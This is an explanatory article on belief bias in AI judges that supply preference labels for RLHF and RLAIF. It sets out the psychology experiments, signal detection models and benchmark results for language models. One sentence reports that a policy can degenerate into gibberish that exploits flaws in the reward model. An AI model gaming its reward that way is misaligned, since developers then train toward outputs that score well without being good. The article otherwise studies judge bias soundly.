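# Human-like reasoning biases in AI judges that supply preference labels

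## What is an AI judge, and how do its preference labels train a model?

An AI judge is a language model that a developer asks to score an answer or choose between answers. Some judges only grade finished models, while others help train new ones. To help train a model, the judge reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks one. The developer stores the pick as a preference label, a record of which answer won. Training on thousands of these labels changes how a model writes. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people pick the answers and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge does.

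People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Researchers have found the same bias in language models. An AI judge with this bias would sometimes reward an answer for reaching a familiar conclusion even though its reasoning is invalid, and the next model would be trained on that reward.

### Validity, soundness and believability

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the subject matter. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Believability is a property of single statements, and depends on how well a statement fits what the reasoner already believes about the world.

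The premises "No X can fly" and "Some Y can fly" imply that some Y are not X, since the Ys that fly cannot be Xs, but they do not imply that some X are not Y, because every X could be a Y. Using each conclusion with penguins as X and birds as Y, and then the reverse, gives four versions of the syllogism.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No penguins can fly. Some birds can fly. Therefore some birds are not penguins. | No birds can fly. Some penguins can fly. Therefore some penguins are not birds. |
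| **Invalid** | No birds can fly. Some penguins can fly. Therefore some birds are not penguins. | No penguins can fly. Some birds can fly. Therefore some penguins are not birds. |

Only the valid, believable version is sound. The valid, unbelievable version starts from false premises, but if they were true, its conclusion would be true too. The invalid, unbelievable version goes from two true premises to a false conclusion, which proves that its form is invalid. The invalid, believable version has the same form. Its conclusion happens to be true, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

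A reasoner who judged each argument only by whether its conclusion was believable would still get two of the four right, accepting the valid, believable one and rejecting the invalid, unbelievable one. They would get the other two wrong, because validity and believability lead to opposite answers there. A test for belief bias needs problems like these two, which are called conflict items.

### From a choice to a trained model

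*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the usual RLHF process as three stages. A developer first trains a model to imitate good demonstrations, then fits a reward model to preference data, then trains the first model to earn higher rewards. In RLAIF, an AI model supplies the preferences instead of people. Developers collect comparisons partly because picking the best of several responses is much easier than writing a good one, as Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*.

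The name RLAIF comes from the method in *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), which aimed to train an assistant at the AI company Anthropic to be harmless without human labels for harm. The researchers had a partly trained assistant write two responses to each harmful prompt, then used a multiple-choice question to ask a language model which response was better according to a written principle. With early judges, a developer could compare the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B. Judges now more commonly write out their reasoning before selecting an answer, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The prompt for one such judge, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), instructs the model to propose its own criteria for the question, weight them, analyse the responses step by step,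 and score each response from 1 to 10.

However the judge gets there, a comparison leaves behind a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The standard link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

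P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives them, and P is the probability that the judge picks A. The sigmoid is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probability. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the picks in the whole dataset as probable as possible.

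The scores are those that best predict the judge's choices, and that formula has no term for truth or validity. So r will tend to rise with whatever the judge prefers, whether that is sound arguments or agreeable conclusions.

In the last stage, the model under training (the "policy") writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without it, Srivastava and Aggarwal explain, the policy can degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. The reward model extends the judge's habits to the answers it rewards at this stage, most of which no judge has read.

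Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which uses DPO to compare human with AI labels, gives the objective in full. The objective keeps the sigmoid but replaces each score r with β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how far the policy can move from that copy. Training widens the gap in this value between the answer labelled as chosen and the one labelled as rejected.

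### How AI labels became ordinary

Bai and colleagues used AI labels for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness, then trained one preference model on the mixture. They had first checked whether language models could judge answers, using 438 comparisons that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The larger models judged much better when they wrote out a chain of thought first, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human feedback.

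A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found comparable performance. The AI labels improved on a supervised baseline even when the labeller was the same checkpoint as the model to be trained. A variant in which the judge scores answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model, did better than their standard version. These results were important for the spread of the method, but the three tasks depend mostly on tone, coverage and tact, so a judge could do well on all of them and still be poor at telling whether a conclusion follows.

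Price was another major reason to use AI labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. For a helpfulness task, Banerjee and colleagues estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled example and about one cent for a synthetic one, which includes generating the conversation as well as judging it. At those prices, a hundred dollars buys 76 human-labelled examples or nearly ten thousand synthetic ones. At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. On helpfulness, human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models they trained. On summarisation, it never did. However, an AI judge also graded the results, so any bias it shared with the labelling judge would have favoured the synthetic data.

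### Where AI judges supply the signal now

Developers often don't need an AI judge for mathematics and code, because a program can compare a final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. AI judges have the most influence where no such check exists, including for most arguments in ordinary prose.

When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it listed "rankings of possible responses" among the kinds of training data that Claude itself constructs, and said that all of these can be used to train future versions. Anthropic also engages crowd workers for preference selection, according to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar practice at the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the model to give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per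 question. On RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better of two answers, taking the majority of six votes raised DeepSeek-V3's score on reasoning items from 84.3 to 89.2.

Much of the newer work uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often written for a single prompt. The judge marks an answer on each criterion separately. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write researched, cited answers. Its judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted marks make up the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. The model being trained marked the answers, and it also ranked candidate answers so that the researchers could estimate each criterion's weight. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a related research method that trains a model to write rubrics.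 The aim is for a reasoning judge that follows the rubric to agree as closely as possible with an existing reward model, so a rubric that reproduced the reward model's mistakes would also score well.

*DR Tulu* presents concrete, well-defined items as a protection against judge bias. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more cautious about the design and warns of "a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier". Which description fits probably depends on the item. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, and its first criterion is that the response includes exactly five. A judge's beliefs about the world can hardly affect that count. They could more easily affect a judgment of whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but rubrics do not always include that criterion. Lambert also reprints a prompt for generating science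 rubrics, which calls for an "essential" item on the final answer where the question needs a clear conclusion, and an "important" item where reasoning should come before the answer. A response could satisfy both items even if its reasoning did not support its answer.

### Noise and bias

All labellers make mistakes, and it matters a lot for training whether those mistakes are random. Random errors are called label noise. For example, a tired annotator might click the wrong button, or two answers might be so close that either could be picked. These errors tend to cancel out across many labels, so collecting more labels helps. Bias is error in the same direction whenever a particular feature appears. More labels from the same source repeat the error, and the reward model learns to treat the feature as part of what makes an answer good.

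Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". A study by Banerjee and colleagues illustrates the low noise of AI labels. Their labelling judge voted 32 times on every pair, and on average 91.9% of the votes on helpfulness and 88.1% on summarisation matched the majority for that pair. Two people who compared answers in the same study agreed with each other on 80% and 60% of the items, respectively. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a model's agreement with itself differs from agreement between two people, and the people saw only 50 comparisons per task. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that a self-consistent judge need not reflect human preferences.

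Voting over repeated judgements reduces noise but leaves most biases in place. Position bias is an exception. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, shuffling the order turns that preference into noise, which the votes then average out. Banerjee and colleagues shuffled for this reason. Bias caused by an argument's conclusion is harder to remove, because the conclusion is part of the answer and stays the same in every judgement. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) lists length, position and a preference for output from the judge's own model family among the documented biases. It also compared AI preferences with what users of online platforms engaged with, and found that the AI preferences were internally consistent but did not necessarily carry over to real answers. The AI preferences may also have put too much weight on explicit logical presentation, which is a problem when a judge is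 used to assess logic, because a bad argument can be presented that way too.

Calling a source "high in bias" also requires a standard to measure the bias against. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) compares the probability that an AI evaluator prefers one answer with the probability that people do, and treats the gap between them as the problem. This comparison is sensible for tone or helpfulness, but it can mislead for deductive reasoning, because a judge that accepted exactly the invalid arguments people accept would show no gap. The standard for deductive reasoning has to be validity, and by that standard human labels may not be low in bias either.

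Suppose a prompt reads: "Every habit that protects the heart lowers blood pressure. Regular walking lowers blood pressure. Does it follow that regular walking protects the heart?" Answer A is yes, because walking has the effect that all heart-protecting habits share. Answer B is no, because the first statement allows for habits that lower blood pressure without protecting the heart, so the two statements can't show that walking protects it, though it may well do so. B is right. A judge with a strong belief bias would pick A, because nearly everyone believes A's conclusion and B seems like a quibble. It would still pick A if asked 32 times, with the answers in either order. The stored label would be the same as if A's argument had been valid, and fitting the reward model to it would raise r(A) relative to r(B).

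## How do beliefs distort deductive reasoning in people?

Since at least the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether people judge an argument by its conclusion, mostly using syllogisms. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) introduces belief bias with this example: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. Many people accept this argument as valid, but it has the same flaw as the one about walking and the heart.

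### The 1983 experiments

Much of the early evidence was weak. Some studies found small effects and ran no significance tests. Others had the same people rate the believability and the validity of arguments in one session, so one rating could influence the other. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, designed three experiments to avoid these problems, and most later studies copied their design.

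The experiments used the same two forms as the penguin syllogisms, with subjects such as cigarettes and police dogs. A separate group of raters found it easy to believe that some addictive things are not cigarettes, and hard to believe that some cigarettes are not addictive. People often take "all A are B" to mean that all B are A, which can make an invalid argument look valid. The experiments ruled out this misreading by using premises that began with "no" or "some", which mean the same thing when their terms are swapped.

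In Experiment 1, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged one argument of each kind. The premises were embedded in passages of about 80 words, written like news articles. The instructions told students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. In Experiment 2, which had 64 students, one group saw the premises without the surrounding passage, and another group didn't have to explain its answers. Neither change made a significant difference. In Experiment 3, 32 students each judged eight arguments, with more stress on the rule that "yes" meant the conclusion had to follow.

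| Share of students who accepted the argument | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Later work sometimes gives the figures as 89%, 56%, 71% and 10%, which are averages over all 120 students.

The students did respond to logic, and accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in every experiment. But when an argument's validity conflicted with the believability of its conclusion, they were right only 27%, 48% and 43% of the time across the experiments.

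Belief also mattered more when the argument was invalid. In Experiment 1, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and 84 points for invalid ones. The increases were 24 points for valid arguments and 53 for invalid ones in Experiment 2, and 38 and 61 points in Experiment 3, where the difference between the two increases fell just short of statistical significance. Psychologists call this pattern the interaction between logic and belief, and came to expect any theory of belief bias to explain it.

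Some of the students thought aloud as they worked, and Evans and colleagues sorted the transcripts by the order in which students mentioned the premises and the conclusion. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, students who mentioned only the conclusion followed their beliefs and rejected the argument 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who worked from the premises to the conclusion. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, the two groups accepted it 73% and 54% of the time, respectively. Attending to the premises was associated with better reasoning, but students who did so still accepted the invalid argument more than half the time.

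### The four-card problem

Belief bias is one kind of content effect, and Peter Wason's 1966 selection task shows another. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, K, 3 and 7. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other." The right answer is A and 7, since only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people pick A alone, or A and 3. Turning over the 3 can't help, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Typically only about one person in ten answers correctly.

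The problem becomes much easier if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show beer, Coke, 22 and 16. About three-quarters of the students whom Richard Griggs and James Cox tested in 1982 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The rule has the same logical form as before, but people already know what a violation looks like. Familiarity may not fully explain the improvement, because people given the letter version have to test whether a rule is true, while those given the drinking version accept the rule and look for who might be breaking it, which is arguably easier. Either way, knowledge of the world helps people here, whereas it misled them on the 1983 conflict items.

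### Why people lean on belief

One simple explanation of the interaction, the selective scrutiny account, is that people accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only of those they don't. This fits Experiment 1, where validity made no difference to the acceptance of believable conclusions. It fits the later experiments less well, since validity raised acceptance of believable conclusions by 20 and 24 points. The transcripts are also evidence against it, because students went on from the conclusion to the premises only slightly more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. If the account were right, people should also take longer over unbelievable conclusions, but Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, cites studies in which they spent more time on believable ones.

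In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compared selective scrutiny with misinterpreted necessity, the account that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The premises of the invalid arguments in the 1983 study were consistent with the conclusion but did not prove it, and people who are unsure how to judge such arguments may rely on whether they believe the conclusion. That would explain why belief matters more for invalid arguments, but not why it matters so much for valid ones.

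According to mental model theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion holds in it. Take the invalid argument that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Someone might first picture expensive addictive drugs alongside cheap, harmless cigarettes, and in that situation the conclusion holds. It takes more work to think of a counterexample, such as a world where every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette and the cheap cigarettes are not addictive. Both premises are then true and the conclusion is false. According to the theory, people look for such a counterexample mainly when they disbelieve the conclusion. In a later variant, selective processing theory, people check the conclusion against their beliefs before they do any logic, then look for support if they believe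 it and for a refutation if they don't.

Many psychologists explain belief bias through dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic judgment and slower, effortful reasoning. In the theory's traditional form, people first answer from belief and sometimes correct that answer by reasoning. Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes found support for this in 2005, when giving people only ten seconds to answer increased belief bias.

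But people can also reach the logical answer quickly. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 people were slower and less accurate on conflict items, where belief and logic point to different answers. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* proposes that people process belief and logic in parallel, notice when the two disagree, and need time to settle the conflict. Slow answers alone are weak evidence for this, because conflict items could simply be harder. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) provided stronger evidence. They asked people for an immediate answer, under time pressure and while holding a pattern in memory, and then for a considered one. Most people whose considered answer was correct had already given it the first time. So some people seem to avoid the bias through intuition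 rather than deliberation.

### Separating ability from willingness

A reasoner who accepts an invalid argument may be unable to tell it from a valid one, or may just be quick to say "valid". Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) explain how it applies to syllogisms in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*. Each argument seems more or less strong to the reasoner. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid ones seem stronger than some valid ones. The reasoner says "valid" whenever an argument's perceived strength passes a threshold, called the criterion.

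If the strengths in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread, then two numbers describe the reasoner:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the acceptance rate for valid arguments and F is the acceptance rate for invalid ones. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the averages for valid and invalid arguments, and it is zero when the reasoner can't distinguish the two. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the reasoner readily says "valid" and positive when they are reluctant to.

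For believable conclusions in Experiment 3, z(0.91) is 1.34 and z(0.67) is 0.44. That makes d' 0.90 and c −0.89. The same calculation for all three experiments gives these values:

| | d', believable | d', unbelievable | c, believable | c, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.00 | 1.30 | −1.41 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.67 | 1.43 | −0.75 | 0.41 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.90 | 1.63 | −0.89 | 0.74 |

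At face value, students were much readier to say "valid" when they believed the conclusion, and also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But the samples were small, and the d' of zero in Experiment 1 would have been about 0.25 if one more student had rejected the invalid, believable argument. The rates also pool answers from people who may have had quite different criteria for saying "valid", which can distort d'.

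### Is belief bias only a change in willingness?

In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that believable conclusions make people more willing to accept an argument but don't change how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Validity had seemed to matter more when conclusions were unbelievable, but they argued that this interaction came from subtracting percentages. Suppose someone distinguishes valid from invalid arguments equally well whatever the conclusion (a d' of 1), but has a lower criterion for accepting believable conclusions (−1) than unbelievable ones (0.3). With believable conclusions, they will accept 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones, a gap of 24 points. With unbelievable conclusions, they will accept 58% and 21%, a gap of 37 points. They seem to reason better about unbelievable conclusions, though only the criterion differs, because the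 same difference in argument strength produces a smaller gap when percentages are near 0 or 100.

Something close to this happened in an experiment by Stephens and colleagues. The gap was 27 points for believable conclusions and 34 for unbelievable ones. That difference was statistically significant, but the formula gives similar values of d' for the two, 0.80 and 0.89.

Dube, Rotello and Heit tested their idea by asking people how confident they were in each verdict. They treated each confidence level as a stricter or looser criterion, which gave several pairs of H and F to plot. Subtracting percentages is only appropriate if these points fall on a straight line, but they fell on a curve, with believable and unbelievable conclusions at different positions along the same curve. Believable conclusions had made people more willing to say "valid" without changing how well they could tell valid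 from invalid arguments.

The three researchers didn't trust the simple d' either, because their data suggested that valid arguments vary more in strength than invalid ones. If so, d' comes out too high when the criterion is strict and too low when it is lenient. The students in the 1983 study were strict about unbelievable conclusions and lenient about believable ones, so this error would raise d' for unbelievable conclusions and lower it for believable ones, which matches the direction of the difference in the table.

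Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 with a different kind of model, in which people have no graded sense of how strong an argument is. With probability r, a person works out whether the argument is valid and answers correctly. Otherwise they guess, and say "valid" with probability g. In the simplest case, where r is the same for valid and invalid arguments, the rate of "valid" answers is H = r + (1 − r)g for valid arguments and F = (1 − r)g for invalid ones. Then H − F equals r, so subtracting the percentages does measure reasoning. For Experiment 3 this gives an r of 0.24 for believable conclusions and 0.47 for unbelievable ones, while g falls from 0.88 to 0.11. Klauer and Kellen reported that their model fitted the 2010 data somewhat better than the signal detection model did, and that belief affected reasoning as well as guessing. Dube, Rotello and Heit answered that it fitted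 better because it was more flexible, as Trippas recounts.

In *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018) applied a model of the same family to the answers of 354 people, who could also answer "I don't know". They found clear evidence that belief changed how people guessed, but inconclusive evidence on whether it changed their reasoning.

The signal detection result is also ambiguous. A believable conclusion might lower the criterion, or it might make both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger, and the standard model predicts identical answers in either case. Stephens and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by showing one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief just made arguments seem stronger, each group would set its criterion to suit the arguments it saw, and the bias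 should vanish. The bias remained, as the believable group accepted 82% of valid arguments and 58% of invalid ones, compared with 75% and 34% in the unbelievable group. The simple formula would give d' values of 0.71 and 1.09, but a fuller model that used confidence ratings fitted just as well with discriminability held equal across the groups. Stephens and colleagues concluded that belief moves the criterion. However, both groups began with the same four abstract practice problems and might have taken a common standard from those.

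Dries Trippas and several sets of co-authors have shown that the effect of belief on deductive reasoning depends on the person and the problem. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that belief affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Trippas and colleagues combined 22 sets of confidence ratings from 993 people, and allowed for differences between people and between syllogisms. Discriminability, which measures how well people tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, which is no real difference. The model's bell curves for valid and invalid syllogisms had about the same spread, so the simple d' is a usable measure of discriminability if the analysis doesn't pool everyone together.

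That average hid a difference between more and less reflective people. In one of the studies, 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who solved at least one had a d' of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For those who solved none, the values were 0.49 and 0.55. So the more reflective people reasoned better about conclusions they disbelieved, as they would if disbelief prompted them to look for counterexamples. The shift in willingness is the more dependable finding because it appears under both kinds of model, but it probably doesn't account for all of belief bias in everyone.

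### What this means for a remedy

If belief only changes how readily people accept a conclusion, teaching them logic addresses the wrong problem, and it would be better to design the task so that this readiness doesn't matter. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) did this by showing people two syllogisms side by side and asking which was valid. Both conclusions were equally believable, so a tendency to accept believable conclusions didn't help people choose, and the belief bias disappeared. When people could see only one set of premises at a time, the bias returned as a difference in accuracy, and they again did better with unbelievable conclusions. Where belief lowers the quality of the reasoning itself, people need prompting to examine conclusions they already believe.

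AI judges often compare two answers as well, but a comparison protects against the bias only if the two conclusions are equally believable. For the reasoner with a d' of 1 and criteria of −1 and 0.3, a believable conclusion has the same effect as adding 1.3 to the argument's strength. Given one valid and one invalid argument with equally believable conclusions, this reasoner would pick the valid one about 76% of the time. If only the invalid argument had a believable conclusion, that would fall to about 42%, which is below chance.

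### When belief is a good guide

Outside the laboratory, people are rarely told to assume that the premises are true. Anyone who is sure that a conclusion is false can be just as sure that the argument for it is flawed, because either the argument is invalid or, as Evans and colleagues point out, it has a false premise. Most people rightly reject the well-known "proof" that 1 equals 2 even before finding its flaw, a hidden division by zero. Trippas and colleagues also accept that relying on prior belief is often sensible, but not where the task is to assess the argument itself, as in a court of law.

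This defence might explain some of the laboratory results, since students may have rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions because the premises struck them as false. Evans and colleagues doubted that this was the main cause, because 70% of the students who reasoned from premises to conclusion accepted those arguments. Later experimenters put a nonsense word in the premises so that neither would look false by itself. One such argument is that no drinks are krabbers and some krabbers are beers, so some beers are not drinks. Belief bias persisted, but people could still have rejected the premises as false, because anyone who knows that all beers are drinks can work out that the two premises can't both be true.

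The defence is better at justifying the rejection of arguments than their acceptance, because a false conclusion proves that something is wrong with an argument, while a true one doesn't show that the argument is good. Students in the 1983 study most often went wrong by accepting invalid arguments for conclusions they believed. That mistake does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether some addictive things are not cigarettes, but it matters when they use the same form of argument on a question whose answer they don't already know.

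## Do language models show the same belief bias?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could learn people's reasoning errors along with their knowledge. Models from 2022 and 2023 showed a belief bias much like people's. Many newer models get nearly every simple syllogism right, at least when they reason before answering. The bias can return when a model has to answer without reasoning first, particularly if the deduction is long.

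### Three tasks for people and models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early and detailed comparison of people and language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), which tested both on three kinds of problem. The 2022 version covered only models. They ran the human experiments in 2023 and published the journal version in 2024. They wrote new problems, because models might have seen the classic ones in training, and gave people and models closely matched instructions. In the main sample, 625 people in the UK each answered one problem of each kind.

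The five models were Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, without having it write out any reasoning. For the syllogisms and the card problem, they also corrected for any answer a model favoured regardless of the question.

In the easiest task, people and models chose how to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The options were "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows from the premise, and "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true but contradicts it. People and models usually chose correctly, and content made no significant difference to their accuracy.

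The syllogisms were harder for everyone. People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. Like the students in 1983, they erred mainly by accepting arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. Belief and validity also interacted significantly in people, GPT-3.5, Flan-PaLM 2 and the larger PaLM 2, as they did in 1983. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 showed no such interaction, and their answers depended mostly on the conclusion.

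The third task was Wason's card problem. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People did no better than chance overall, even after the researchers recruited 360 more and offered them a bonus for the right answer. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance when the rule was realistic, such as one requiring passengers on foreign trips to have shown a passport, but not when it was arbitrary, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions. Realistic rules also helped the models, though the advantage was significant for three of them and just short of significance for the other two. The models were generally more accurate than people and gained more from realistic content.

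Even among syllogisms of the same kind, the ones that people found harder tended to be harder for the models. Lampinen and colleagues also measured each model's confidence as the gap in log-probability between its top answer and the next one. After controlling for content and correctness, they found that models were more confident on the inference problems and syllogisms that people answered quickly, though the link was weaker for syllogisms. They found no such link for the card problem.

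People and models made different mistakes on the cards. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, such as the A and the 3 out of A, K, 3 and 7, a tendency psychologists call matching bias. The models made fewer matching errors, but more often picked a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as the K. When the scoring didn't correct for favoured answers, some models' errors looked more like people's.

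The content effects persisted under most changes of method. Lampinen and colleagues removed the instructions, added worked examples and switched off the scoring correction. Without the correction, several models called every syllogism valid, but the others still showed the effect. Worked examples raised accuracy a little but didn't eliminate the effect. Larger models were more accurate but not always less affected by content, and training a model to follow instructions made no consistent difference.

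### A score for the content effect

To compare models, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on how often a model says "valid" in general. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, introduced one as part of a study of how models represent validity internally. It takes the difference that believability makes to accuracy on valid arguments, and the difference it makes on invalid ones, and averages the two:

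Δ(valid) = accuracy on valid, believable items − accuracy on valid, unbelievable items

Δ(invalid) = accuracy on invalid, unbelievable items − accuracy on invalid, believable items

content effect = ½[Δ(valid) + Δ(invalid)]

A model that judged arguments only by whether their conclusions were believable would score 1. Each gap is between arguments of equal validity, so a model that ignored believability would score 0, as would one that answered "invalid" every time.

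The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms from all 64 combinations of premise forms and ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions were true in the real world and half were false. They tested ten open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on the 30% of syllogisms they had set aside for this purpose. Each model first answered with a single word and then, in a separate run, wrote a chain of thought before answering. The results for two of the models were as follows.

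| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.00 | 98.67 | 97.33 | 95.31 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.92 | 93.10 | 60.92 | 92.50 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.50 | 86.64 | 90.83 | 99.10 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.04 | 100.00 | 97.06 | 99.90 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

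For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, the gaps are 100 − 60.92 = 39.08 points and 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points. Their average is 34.8 points, or 0.348. With a chain of thought the score fell to 0.096, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.213 to almost nothing. (The accuracies in the last column actually average to 0.018 and not to the printed 0.014, but the difference is trivial.)

The same formula gives 0.47 for the average results of the 1983 students. The ten models' scores ranged from 0.063, for Qwen3-32B, to 0.418, for Qwen2.5-7B answering directly. So the most biased model came close to the students, though it was tested on different syllogisms.

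However, belief affected the students most when an argument was invalid, whereas it affected nine of the ten models more when the argument was valid. In the tenth model, the effect was the same for both. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was 71 points on valid arguments and 12 on invalid ones. This model typically erred by rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions, while the students typically erred by accepting invalid arguments with true ones.

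This may reflect the problems more than the models. The invalid arguments in the 1983 study were tempting because their premises were at least consistent with their conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose their invalid conclusions at random, so some clearly don't follow. For example, one argument goes from "No trees are evergreens" and "No trees are pines" to "All evergreens are pines". A model could reject that without much skill, so belief is less likely to mislead it.

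Qwen3-14B also differed from people in how believability affected its ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. When it answered directly, d', which measures that ability, was about 3.3 for believable conclusions and 2.2 for unbelievable ones. In the 1983 data, people's simple d' was lower for believable conclusions. Like people, the model was readier to answer "valid" when the conclusion was believable, with c at −0.3 for believable conclusions and 0.8 for unbelievable ones. If the model's difference in d' holds on other problems, a remedy that only adjusts how readily a model accepts arguments would leave some of the bias in place.

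### Which newer models still show it?

Tests of more recent models give very different results depending on the model and its settings. For *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,000 valid syllogisms in Japanese, all with unbelievable conclusions. The March 2026 version of the study includes models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. It also gives scores on more than 300 problems in which belief and logic conflict, taken from NeuBAROCO, an older set of syllogisms for studying several human-like biases.

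| Accuracy (%) | BIS Reasoning | NeuBAROCO conflict items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning effort | 99.7 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 99.6 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.3 | 78.4 |
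| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2 | 61.1 |

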